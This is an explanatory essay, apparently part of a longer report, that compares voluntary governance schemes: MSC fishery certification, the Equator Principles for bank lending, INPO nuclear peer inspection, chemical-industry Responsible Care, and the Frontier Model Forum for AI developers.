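For most of the scheme's history, a lawyer acting as independent adjudicator heard objections. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010), a commentary, criticised the appointment of a lawyer rather than a scientist. The adjudicator reviewed the certifier's assessment and did not reassess the fishery. An objector had to show a serious procedural flaw, a factual mistake, evidence the certifier had ignored, or a score no reasonable certifier could have given. If the objector succeeded, the certifier reconsidered and still made the final decision.

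MSC has been testing a different objections procedure since February 2025. The adjudicator now checks only whether the objector is eligible, and technical experts from ASI, which also oversees FSC's certifiers, investigate the objection. Hearings take place only in exceptional cases. MSC expects most objections to take two or three months, down from as many as nine, and to cost less because few parties will need lawyers. Objectors may no longer use this procedure to challenge the standard itself. When ASI reviewed 50 past objections, it agreed with the adjudicators more than 95 per cent of the time. That suggests the new procedure is consistent with the old one, but it is unlikely to reassure those who thought the old one too lenient.

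Only those who took part earlier can object. MSC has heard that fewer outsiders take part in assessments because the requirements are complex and meeting them takes time and money. It is consulting on simpler rules until 8 December 2026.

### How much fish, and who asked for it

Fisheries with an MSC certificate accounted for 18.4 per cent of the world's wild marine catch in March 2026, up from roughly 10 per cent in 2012. Including fisheries under assessment, suspended or in MSC's improvement programme, the share was 19.5 per cent, down from 20.6 per cent a year earlier (MSC, *Annual report 2025 summary*). The number of participating fisheries rose from 738 to 789 over that year while their catch fell from 16.1 to 15.5 million tonnes, so the fisheries that joined were mostly small.

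A few large fisheries account for much of the total. The Alaska pollock fishery alone landed almost 1.5 million tonnes in 2024. Coverage is high for white fish such as cod and pollock (72 per cent of the world catch) and for the main commercial tunas (62 per cent). *US fisheries lead the world in MSC sustainability certification*, in National Fisherman, puts coverage in the United States at 90 per cent by volume. Coverage is far lower in much of Asia, which eats about 70 per cent of the world's seafood.

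Retailers created most of the demand, as they had for timber. Walmart promised in 2006 to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC fisheries by 2011. In January 2011 it reported that 73 per cent of its seafood was certified, a figure that included farmed fish certified under another scheme. Christian and colleagues argue that the promise put pressure on MSC to certify big fisheries faster. Kroger in the United States and Woolworths in Australia made similar pledges. More recently, the British frozen-food chain Iceland reached 100 per cent certified sourcing for its own-brand wild seafood, and all of Tesco's own-brand tuna carried the MSC label by the end of 2025.

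Companies sold 1.5 million tonnes of seafood with the MSC label in 2025-26, about a tenth of what certified boats landed. Some of the gap is weight lost in processing, and some certified fish goes to fishmeal or to buyers who do not use the label. Fleets may still want the certificate because supermarkets can refuse to deal with them without it. Some also earn more. After MSC certified a Pacific albacore fishery in 2007, the price its fishermen received rose by 32 per cent.

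### Nineteen objections, one success

Christian and colleagues collected all 19 formal objections that groups had filed by the end of 2012. Only one had stopped a certification. The fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12 per cent of certified fisheries but 35 per cent of certified tonnage, so the disputes involved some of the scheme's largest fisheries.

Certifiers have considerable discretion. Canada's longline fleet caught about 20,000 swordfish a year and also hooked some 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles. The certifier passed it with six conditions on ecosystem effects. A harpoon fleet with no unwanted catch earned a perfect ecosystem score and received the same label. Objectors to the Pacific hake certification complained that the certifier had disregarded a new stock assessment showing a high risk of overfishing. The adjudicator ruled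 that the certifier was entitled to do so because the new assessment had appeared while the certifier's own assessment was under way.

Several of the paper's authors worked for groups that had filed objections, including Oceana, Greenpeace and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. This affects how they interpret the count but does not change it. A low success rate could mean that adjudicators were lenient or that many objections were weak. The hake and swordfish cases suggest a third explanation, that the certifiers followed rules that permitted the result.

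MSC, which counts differently, reports that objectors challenged 46 completed assessments from 2001 onwards. It says that two of these challenges kept a fishery from being certified, that adjudicators dismissed just over a tenth after a hearing without any changes, and that four in five changed the assessment in some way. In Chile, for example, an objection to a hake fishery ended with the fleet agreeing to use "snatch blocks", which pull cables under the water so that albatrosses do not hit them. The two counts are compatible, because objections often improve the terms of a certificate, but objectors who want a fishery denied the label almost never succeed.

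### Are certified stocks healthy?

A fish stock typically grows fastest at 20 to 50 per cent of its unfished size. The largest catch that fishermen can take from it year after year is the maximum sustainable yield, and the stock size that supports that catch is called B<sub>MSY</sub>. Overfishing is fishing hard enough to push a stock below this size or hold it below.

The marine biologist Rainer Froese and the lawyer Alexander Proelß used this yardstick in *Evaluation and Legal Assessment of Certified Seafood* (2012) and found that 31 per cent of the MSC stocks with usable data were both too small and still subject to overfishing. In *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss* (2013), Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, who were MSC staff and advisers, objected to the definition. They argued that a stock is "overfished" only when it drops below a lower limit, usually about half of B<sub>MSY</sub>, and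 that a stock between that limit and B<sub>MSY</sub> is "depleted" and needs rebuilding.

In *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?*, Froese and Proelß responded to the rebuttal's analysis of 45 certified stocks. They pointed out that 27 per cent of those stocks were below B<sub>MSY</sub> and 16 per cent were subject to overfishing by MSC's own assessment. The two sides thus disagreed more about definitions than about the condition of the stocks. Friend of the Sea, a rival label, accepted the critics' definitions and dropped three stocks.

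Gutiérrez and colleagues compared those 45 stocks with 179 uncertified ones, 25 of which had been pre-assessed and advised not to apply.

| | Certified | Uncertified | Advised not to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks above B<sub>MSY</sub> | 74% | 44% | 16% |
| Fishing pressure low enough to hold or rebuild the stock | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| Small stock and continued overfishing | 9% | 28% | 44% |

They add that a perfectly managed stock would fluctuate around B<sub>MSY</sub> and spend half its time below it, so 74 per cent above it is better than the target implies. Their 2019 *Correction* disclosed that six of the 22 authors had been MSC employees. Thirteen had no direct link to MSC. The critics Froese and Proelß reached a similar result. They found healthy, moderately fished stocks three to four times as common among certified seafood as elsewhere, and concluded that buying certified seafood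 was still reasonable.

The label is therefore a fairly good guide to which stocks are in better condition. Whether certification improved those stocks is harder to establish, because the pre-assessment screens out weak fisheries before they can enter the figures. In a 2011 study that MSC commissioned from the certifier MRAG, 9 per cent of fisheries rose from below 80 to 80 or above on a measure of stock status after certification, and another 9 per cent fell below 80. MRAG found the greatest potential for change before certification, when fisheries try to reach the minimum. MSC counts 675 improvements in the three years to March 2026, including a cut of almost 90 per cent in the unwanted catch of coral and sponge by a trawl fishery in British Columbia. The count does not show how many would have happened without certification.

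The disputed definitions affected which stocks could stay certified. For example, managers had set the lower limit for North Sea saithe at about a fifth of B<sub>MSY</sub>, so the stock could shrink below half of B<sub>MSY</sub> and keep its certificate. Froese and Proelß wanted MSC to refuse fisheries where overfishing continued, and to label fish from recovering stocks so that buyers would know. They did not ask it to expel every small stock.

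### Mackerel and the missing quota deal

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic migrate through the waters of several states, which have repeatedly failed to agree on a total catch and how to divide it. After the Faroe Islands left the talks and set their own limit, Marine Scotland, a government body, objected in 2010 to the certification of a Faroese mackerel fleet. It was the only successful objection on Christian and colleagues' list.

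Other mackerel fleets already had certificates. In July 2010 they learned that they would lose their certificates unless the total catch, including that of countries outside the scheme, came back under an international agreement by the end of 2011. The fleets had no power to make such an agreement themselves. MSC's *Mackerel certificates suspended by certifiers* acknowledges that they had worked hard for one, but certifiers suspended their certificates.

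The fleets later regained their certificates but lost them again on 2 March 2019, after ICES, the intergovernmental body that advises on catches in the region, warned that the stock was too small. ICES soon raised its estimate from 2.35 to 4.19 million tonnes, well above the healthy level, and the industry expected to get the certificates back. MSC reported that the auditors refused because the states still had no agreement and their combined catch still exceeded the scientific advice. Some fishing companies thought this unfair, but the auditors' caution proved justified. Over 15 years, catches exceeded the advice by 39 per cent on average, according to MSC's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, and by 2025 the stock was below its critical threshold.

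Certifiers have since suspended every certified mackerel, blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring fishery in the region. Retailers and processors who want the label back are pressing governments through a group called NAPA. In late 2025 Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands reached a partial deal. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* sets a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives the four parties just under 80 per cent of it. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that ICES had advised a 77 per cent cut and that the EU and Greenland remained outside the agreement.

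The scheme followed its rules and twice withdrew the label from an unsustainable fishery, but the overfishing continued. A certificate can reward a company for its own conduct, but each government gains by claiming a larger quota, while the fleets bear the loss of the supermarket label. Pressure from buyers eventually reached ministers, but it was too weak to secure the cut that the scientists wanted.

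### How governments responded

Governments manage most of the world's fisheries, so an MSC assessment is also an assessment of the ministry in charge. Many officials disliked the idea of a private London charity doing this. In 2005 the member states of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted voluntary guidelines for fish ecolabels. The guidelines called for independent accreditation, outside audits and an impartial way to resolve disputes, and set minimum requirements for stocks, ecosystems and management.

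To comply with the guidelines, MSC handed the accreditation of certifiers to ASI and revised its objection procedure. Compliance also gave it an answer to its critics. When Froese and Proelß published their figures, MSC replied that its definition of an overfished stock followed FAO's. They countered that the guidelines are not binding and represent the least that governments could agree on, which is a low ambition for a label meant to mark the best. FAO's approval has still helped MSC, and in October 2025 FAO gave it an award for its contribution to sustainable fisheries management.

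Some governments paid for assessments. Alaska's fisheries department was the client when the state's salmon received an early certificate. Western Australia set aside A$14.5 million in 2012 to have its fisheries assessed. An official from the state's fisheries department now chairs MSC's Stakeholder Advisory Council. MSC also receives grants from Britain's environment department and the European Commission. Public money helps fisheries that could not otherwise afford an audit, but it makes the scheme less independent of the fishery managers it assesses.

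Others built their own labels. Alaska's constitution already requires the state to manage fish for sustained yield, and many in its industry saw no reason to pay a foreign body to confirm that it did. The state's seafood marketing agency developed a certificate based on the FAO guidelines, with outside auditors and no logo fee, and in 2012 the largest salmon processors announced that they would stop funding MSC certification. Walmart's policy then put their sales to the retailer at risk. Alaskan politicians protested, and in 2014 Walmart agreed to accept other proof of sustainability. Iceland also created a national label, which the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative, an industry-backed benchmarking body, lists as an approved scheme alongside MSC's. MSC kept its lead, and most American fish, including Alaska pollock, carries its certificate.

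Gulbrandsen attributes the different state responses to certification in forestry and fisheries to historical and structural differences in how governments manage the two resources. Many forests have private owners, and a government could leave certification to them. Fish in the sea have no owner until someone catches them, and a state that already set quotas could not ignore a certifier's judgment of its fisheries. It had to support the private scheme, compete with it or try to shape its rules.

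He argues that both paths strengthened the private programmes. Forest certificates benefited from public purchasing, as in Britain. In fisheries, the FAO guidelines were meant to discipline private labels, but they gave the one that complied an official benchmark to cite. Even the rival labels in Alaska and Iceland adopted outside audits against a published standard.

Gulbrandsen drew the argument from these two cases, so they cannot also test it. He also acknowledges that state involvement can weaken a scheme under other conditions. A strong scheme does not necessarily produce good results. In 2025 MSC had more official recognition than ever before, while the mackerel stock was at its lowest point during the dispute.

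## Project finance: the Equator Principles

MSC could withdraw its label from the mackerel fleets, but it had no leverage over the governments that set the quotas. A bank that finances a dam or a pipeline has a contract with the company that builds it. The Equator Principles are ten rules under which banks agree to write environmental and social conditions into such contracts.

The Equator Principles apply mainly to project finance, in which lenders expect repayment from the income of a single installation, such as a power plant or a mine. The companies behind the project set up a new company that is allowed only to build, own and run it. The new company borrows the money, often from a group of banks called a syndicate. If the project earns too little, the lenders can usually claim only that company's assets, so they have a commercial reason to worry about anything that might stop the project,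 including a lawsuit, a blockade or a cancelled permit.

### Ten banks and a borrowed rulebook

In the 1980s and 1990s, campaigners attacked the World Bank over dams, mines and pipelines that displaced villagers and damaged rivers, and the bank adopted environmental and social safeguards. Private lenders had no common safeguards. Conventus Law (2020) traces the Equator Principles to campaigners' concern that private money was reaching projects in developing countries without such conditions. In 2000 the Rainforest Action Network, which had just won its campaign against Home Depot, began a campaign against Citigroup and urged its customers to cut up their credit cards. Other groups campaigned against the German bank WestLB for financing an oil pipeline through Ecuador's cloud forest.

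The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, worked with a group of banks on a response. Ten of them, including Citigroup and WestLB, launched the Principles in June 2003 and took the detailed standards from IFC. Common rules also reduced the risk that a bank requiring an impact study would lose the deal to a rival that did not. The signatories vote on the text, so the scheme is an industry club, although its standards came from a public institution.

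The signatories have revised the text three times, each time after a consultation, according to the Equator Principles website. The latest revision halved the threshold for corporate loans (Global ELR, *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4*, 2019).

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Rules apply to projects costing US$50 million or more |
| 2006 | Threshold falls to US$10 million; IFC's Performance Standards become the benchmark in low- and middle-income countries; projects need a complaints procedure |
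| 2013 | Rules extend to corporate loans tied to a project, from US$100 million, and to short-term bridge loans; borrowers must report greenhouse gases |
| 2020 | Threshold for corporate loans falls to US$50 million; rules extend to some refinancing; assessments must cover climate risk and human rights |

### From application to loan

If a consortium asks a signatory bank to help finance a dam in Laos, the bank's own staff first place the project in one of three categories. Under the current text (Equator Principles, 2019), Category A is for projects whose potential harm is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for limited harm, mostly confined to one site and largely reversible, and Category C is for little or no harm. A dam that floods villages belongs in Category A. The Equator Principles' *Activity Report 2022* counts 1,336 project loans that year, of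 which 208 were in Category A, 797 in B and 331 in C.

The category determines how much the borrower must do. For the dam, the consortium must produce a full environmental and social impact assessment, consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. The project must also meet IFC's Performance Standards, which cover subjects such as labour, pollution, resettlement and Indigenous peoples.

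In 35 "designated" countries, which belong to the OECD and appear on the World Bank's high-income list, the benchmark is instead the country's own law. The signatories treat meeting both criteria as a sign that a country protects people and nature well, and do not assess its laws. Nearly 40 per cent of the loans reported for 2022 went to projects outside these countries, so IFC's standards were the formal benchmark for only a minority of them.

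An independent consultant, acceptable to the bank and with no direct tie to the borrower, then reviews the assessment. The review is compulsory for Category A projects, and for Category B it depends on the bank's judgment of the risk. The consultant tells the bank where the project falls short and proposes an action plan, or advises that a departure from the standard is justified. The investment manager Hermes notes in *Raising the bar* (2018) that the borrower may pay for this work, much as a company pays for the audit of its accounts. Hermes considers the process robust only if the bank has enough expertise to judge whether the review was thorough.

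Finally, the consortium accepts covenants, which are binding promises in the loan agreement. It must obey national environmental and social law, carry out its management and action plans, and report to the bank at least once a year. Outside experts check on the dam for the life of the loan. If the consortium breaks a covenant, the bank works with it to fix the breach within an agreed grace period. If the breach remains after that, the bank may declare a default, which can allow it to demand early repayment.

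The bank reserves the right to use that last power "as considered appropriate" but has no duty to do so. If the borrower defaults while a dam is half built, the lenders' security is an unfinished dam. Lenders have the most influence before they sign, and they lose some with each payment they release.

### A lender instead of a certifier

Under FSC and MSC, a certifier judges the producer and buyers decide whether the label matters to them. Under the Equator Principles, nobody certifies the project. The lender enforces the rules through the loan contract, which a court can uphold, and this is a stronger sanction than losing a label. But only the lender can use it, because people harmed by the project, such as villagers near a dam, are not parties to the loan and the Principles expressly create no rights for anyone. A lender also has little financial reason to act on harm that doesn't threaten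 the project's income.

The Dutch-based campaign group BankTrack has monitored the scheme since 2003. In 2019 it joined a call from 79 organisations for a central body to hear complaints. According to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), the association of signatories promised to consider one, but its chair later said this would not happen.

*Becoming a Signatory to the EPs* describes a probation of about 18 months, during which a new signatory bank must undergo an independent review of how it applies the rules. Full signatories must repeat the review at least every three years, using a sample of their transactions, and publish a summary. But no certifier attests that a bank complies, and the scheme's office states in *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* that it does not verify the banks' reports or conduct.

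The office would struggle to do so. The Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* lists a chief executive, a technical adviser and a secretariat equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. Each signatory pays £7,500 a year, so 126 signatories together contribute less than £1 million a year, a small fraction of MSC's income.

Borrowing the standards from IFC protects the banks from the charge that they wrote lenient ones for themselves. It also means that IFC can change the rules without them. IFC is revising its Performance Standards and briefed signatories on the revision at a meeting in October 2025 (Equator Principles, 2025). The banks still decide a project's category, whether its assessment is adequate and whether any departure from the standards is justified, and a bank that badly wants a deal can be lenient on all three.

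### Many signatories, little evidence about their conduct

More than forty institutions joined in the three years after the launch. Hermes counted 92 in 37 countries by early 2018, covering over 70 per cent of project finance debt in emerging markets. Membership reached 138 in 38 countries at the end of 2022, after several years of rapid growth in Asia. Most signatories are commercial banks, but Equator Banks Act, a campaign that BankTrack helped to launch, also lists export credit agencies, national development banks and an insurer among them.

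These figures do not show whether signatories lend differently from other banks. To find out, a researcher would need to know which projects the banks turned down and which they made safer, and banks seldom publish either. Banks also name the projects they finance only if the borrower agrees. Signatories reported 632 loans to power projects for 2022 and named 403 of the projects. The German lender KfW IPEX-Bank GmbH (2025) left 27 projects unnamed in one year's report.

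In 2020 BankTrack looked for evidence of consultation and complaints procedures at 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, gas, mining and hydropower. It found no evidence of one or both at 24 projects, including 16 where it found neither. It then examined nine projects more closely. People living near them described the consultation as unsatisfactory and said they had no effective way to seek redress.

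BankTrack campaigns against many of these loans and chose sectors where trouble was likely. A complaints procedure may also exist without leaving a public record. BankTrack's results are therefore weak evidence about signatories in general, but they suggest that people near a risky project may lack a working channel for complaints even when the bank has signed the Principles.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

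The Dakota Access Pipeline runs 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois and carries about half a million barrels of crude oil a day. It crosses under the Missouri River just upstream of where the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe draws its drinking water. The route passes within 500 feet of the tribe's reservation, according to BankTrack, and across land the tribe never ceded.

On 27 July 2016 the tribe sued the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency responsible for approving the river crossing. Five days later 17 lenders completed a US$2.5 billion loan to the project, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending abroad. Citi, Mizuho, TD Bank and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ led the syndicate. The other lenders included ING, BNP Paribas, the Norwegian bank DNB and China's state-owned ICBC.

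The banks said they had followed the Equator Principles, and formally they may have been right. The United States is a designated country, so American law was the benchmark whether the banks put the pipeline in Category A or B. That law did not require the tribe's consent for a project outside Indian country. IFC's standards, however, call for free, prior and informed consent when a project affects land that Indigenous people traditionally own or use.

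In September 2016 the UN's independent expert on Indigenous rights urged a halt to construction, saying the tribe had been "excluded from consultations at the planning stage". Protesters gathered near the crossing, where police used water cannon in sub-zero temperatures. Activists urged people to move their money out of the lending banks, and organisers had counted at least US$52 million in withdrawals by January 2017.

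DNB had promised in November 2016 to use its position to bring about a more constructive process. The Army refused permission for the crossing in December, but the Trump administration granted it on 8 February 2017. That cleared the way for the banks to pay out the remaining US$1.4 billion, as Rainforest Action Network's *RAN Statement on Final Loan Disbursements for Dakota Access Pipeline* (2017) noted.

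ING then sold its US$120 million share of the loan in March, and DNB and BNP Paribas followed. A DNB executive told Reuters (2017) that the attempts at consultation appeared to have been inadequate. BankTrack's *Six banks step away from Dakota Access Pipeline (DAPL) and backers* (2017) reports that the buyers are unknown. The sales ended the three banks' involvement and whatever influence they still had as lenders, but took no money away from the pipeline.

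American law also proved a poor substitute for IFC's standards. Citi and TD Bank obtained an independent assessment, which found that the existing US approach to consulting Indigenous communities fell short of those standards. Citi's chief executive apologised for not focusing enough on consent earlier. In June 2017 a federal judge ruled that the Corps had not adequately considered the effects of an oil spill. In 2020 the court ordered a full environmental review and then a shutdown, but an appeals court blocked the shutdown and the oil kept flowing.

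### The 2020 revision

In May 2017 ten signatory banks from the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy called for changes to the Principles. In a letter made public in BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* (2017), they asked the association to drop the assumption that projects in rich countries need less scrutiny, and called for stronger powers to deal with breaches. Six of the ten had lent to the Dakota Access Pipeline, though BNP Paribas had already sold its share of the loan. None of the four lead banks signed.

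The 2020 text met the first request in part. National law is still the benchmark in designated countries, but the bank must now consider whether IFC's standards could help it deal with a project's particular risks. A separate rule applies everywhere to projects that affect Indigenous peoples' traditional land, move them from it, or damage or exploit their most important cultural heritage. A qualified independent consultant must compare the consultation and its outcome with both national law and IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples. This rule would have required the lenders to Dakota Access to get such a comparison as part of their own checks. Citi and TD Bank obtained theirs only after the protests.

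The banks could still have made the loan. Under the Principles, consent need not be unanimous, and no individual or sub-group has a veto. If it is unclear whether a community has consented, the bank decides, with the consultant's advice, whether to accept a "justified deviation" from IFC's standard. The association also postponed stronger accountability for members and a grievance process, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. BankTrack had wanted signatories to stop financing new fossil fuel projects, but the revision did not require it.

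### The American exits

By early March 2024, Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had left the list of signatories. Citi had helped found the scheme and represented North America on its steering committee as recently as 2022.

*JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BofA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reports the banks' reasons for leaving. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation. JPMorgan said it had its own experts and procedures and was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals". Bank of America said its risk policy would keep the objectives of the Principles, and cited its ability to make independent decisions about clients. All four said the Principles would continue to inform their work. An executive at the campaign group Stand.earth replied that the banks had abandoned "a bare minimum set of standards".

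The restructuring did take place in January 2024, when a company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the old association. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that the signatory rules changed too. But Republican politicians had also been suggesting that membership of environmental groups could breach antitrust law. By January 2025 the same four banks had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a separate climate group, as Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported. Political and legal pressure therefore probably mattered more than the new company structure.

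Antitrust law limits what competing lenders can agree to do together. Under the scheme's rules, signatories must now decide on each loan independently and may not propose a collective boycott of a client, sector or project. A joint refusal to lend would have been the banks' strongest means of pressure on a project such as Dakota Access.

Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network* reports ten voluntary exits from the Principles in 2024, up from five in 2023. Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung joined in March 2025 and left within about a year, before its probation would normally have ended. Nordea, a signatory since 2007, left in April 2026, saying that its own credit procedures now covered the risks the Principles address. As in other voluntary schemes, a member that thinks it no longer needs the group can leave with few consequences.

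Others have joined, including Commerzbank and Garanti BBVA in 2025. None of the four American banks was among the new signatories that the Equator Principles announced up to October 2026. The Equator Principles had 126 members in June 2026.

Despite the exits, signatories reported 25 per cent more transactions under the Principles in 2024 than in 2023. Some of the new demand comes from AI companies' data centres, and in June 2026 the scheme published guidance on applying the Principles to such projects.

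### Use in public rules

Governments lend under similar rules when they support exports. The OECD's Common Approaches, an agreement among member governments on export credit, also sort projects into Categories A, B and C and use IFC's standards. UKEF, the British government's export credit agency, applies them together with the Equator Principles. It completed seven loans and guarantees within the Principles' scope in 2024, including one for a paper mill that it placed in Category A. France's Bpifrance Assurance Export joined the Equator Principles in 2025, and Sweden's export credit agency joined in September 2026. Some public bodies therefore now follow rules that private banks based on a public institution's standards.

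In its 2012 Green Credit Guidelines, China's banking regulator told banks to manage the environmental and social risks of their lending. For projects abroad, banks must pledge publicly to follow international practice. The guidelines do not name the Equator Principles, so banks have some choice over which practice to follow.

The Principles can also become legally binding through other documents. Some laws, treaties and contracts require "good international standards" without defining them, and National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next* describes a growing tendency to use the Principles as the model. A company could then have to meet the Principles even if none of its lenders had signed them.

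## Industry safety bodies: nuclear power, chemicals and the Frontier Model Forum

A bank that leaves the Equator Principles does little harm to the banks that stay. In some industries companies depend on each other far more, because one company's accident can turn the public and the government against all of them. American nuclear utilities and chemical makers each adopted a safety programme after such an accident. The utilities inspect each other, while the chemical makers at first reported on themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has so far done neither.

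### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and about half of its core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found serious failings in training and management, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

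The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after the utilities' fear that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant. The federal Price-Anderson Act also gives utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, all reactor operators must contribute, up to a current maximum of more than US$150 million per reactor.

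About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches crews run the control room and handle simulated emergencies, follows maintenance jobs, reads records and compares what it sees with INPO's written criteria. It presents its findings to the utility's senior managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

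INPO shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives but does not publish them. Rees describes annual conferences at which INPO's president displayed the latest results for each utility by name. An executive whose plant had scored badly sat among people who knew it and who might have to help pay for an accident there.

A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the utilities, insures plants against damage and the cost of buying replacement power. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

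INPO works alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, keeps resident inspectors at each plant, and can fine an operator or order a shutdown. Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much INPO depended on that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO's president then sent the utility's leaders a scathing letter about their recovery plans, which led both the chief executive and the company's president to leave in early 1988.

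INPO's secrecy helps it get candid answers from plant staff but leaves the public little means of judging its work. NRC staff can read the evaluations. The campaign group Critical Mass asked the NRC for INPO reports under freedom of information law, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public.

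American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. They ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity on average in 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors noticed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left there to hold the pressure.

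INPO had an unusual advantage because most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded it. A company could lend its best engineers to a plant in another state without helping a competitor.

### Chemical companies that reported on themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The American association required every member to sign up to codes covering pollution, plant safety, transport, workers' health, emergency planning and the handling of products by customers. Members assessed their own progress on each practice and sent the results to the association, and nobody from outside checked them.

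Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data on more than 3,000 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They drew on the public inventory in which plants must report their toxic releases, and weighted each substance by its toxicity. Because large plants normally emit more than small ones, they measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business. They could then compare members and non-members over time.

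Companies that joined had been polluting more than their size and type of business would predict. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, and the association had not expelled any company for breaking the codes.

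Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), covering 1988 to 2001, found more mixed results. Members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than non-members' comparable plants, but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion costs the company itself a great deal and makes the news, while slowly reducing emissions brings it little benefit.

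Sanctions may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003. Responsible Care had attracted the more polluting firms, but the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which had expelled companies for failing to comply, had not.

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, at headquarters and at a sample of sites. Auditors issued most of the first certificates in the middle of the decade. They check whether a company has procedures for setting targets, finding faults and correcting them, so a company can pass without having lower emissions than its competitors. King and Lenox's results describe the programme before this change and cannot show whether the audits worked.

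### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members finance the Forum, which is a non-profit association. It also set up an AI Safety Fund to pay outside researchers, with more than US$10 million from members and philanthropists. Its founders described its work as researching safety, sharing good practice, and maintaining contact with governments and academics.

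The Frontier Model Forum's main product is published advice. For example, a Forum technical report on capability assessments describes how a developer could test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. A company can then use the result in the safety framework it writes for itself. The Forum's advice can make these tests more alike, which would help outsiders compare them, but each member decides whether to follow it.

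In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This resembles the way INPO circulates lessons from plant incidents. However, INPO can check at the next inspection whether a plant has acted on a warning, while the Forum does not carry out inspections.

| | INPO | Responsible Care, with outside audits | Frontier Model Forum |
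|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Auditors whom the member hires | Nobody on the Forum's behalf |
| What members learn about each other | Every plant's rating | Certification and some reported data | Whatever each company agrees to share |
| Penalty for poor conduct | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | Possible loss of membership | None announced; no known expulsions |
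| Public authority behind it | A regulator that licenses every plant | Agencies that enforce pollution and workplace law | Newer laws that differ between jurisdictions |

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, a guide to AI governance, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers need detailed standards, incentives to follow them and evidence that they do. He mentions the Forum's best practices as a promising source of standards and would let an industry body keep the standards up to date. For incentives, he prefers a federal law with fines. By these criteria, the Forum supplies some of the standards, while INPO, with its insurers and inspectors, supplies some of each.

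Three of the Forum's founders seem to want a stronger body. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan for a new organisation that would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

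The model for the new authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but securities firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. Without compulsory membership and oversight by a public agency, it would have less power over its members than FINRA does, even if its rules were similar.

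### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

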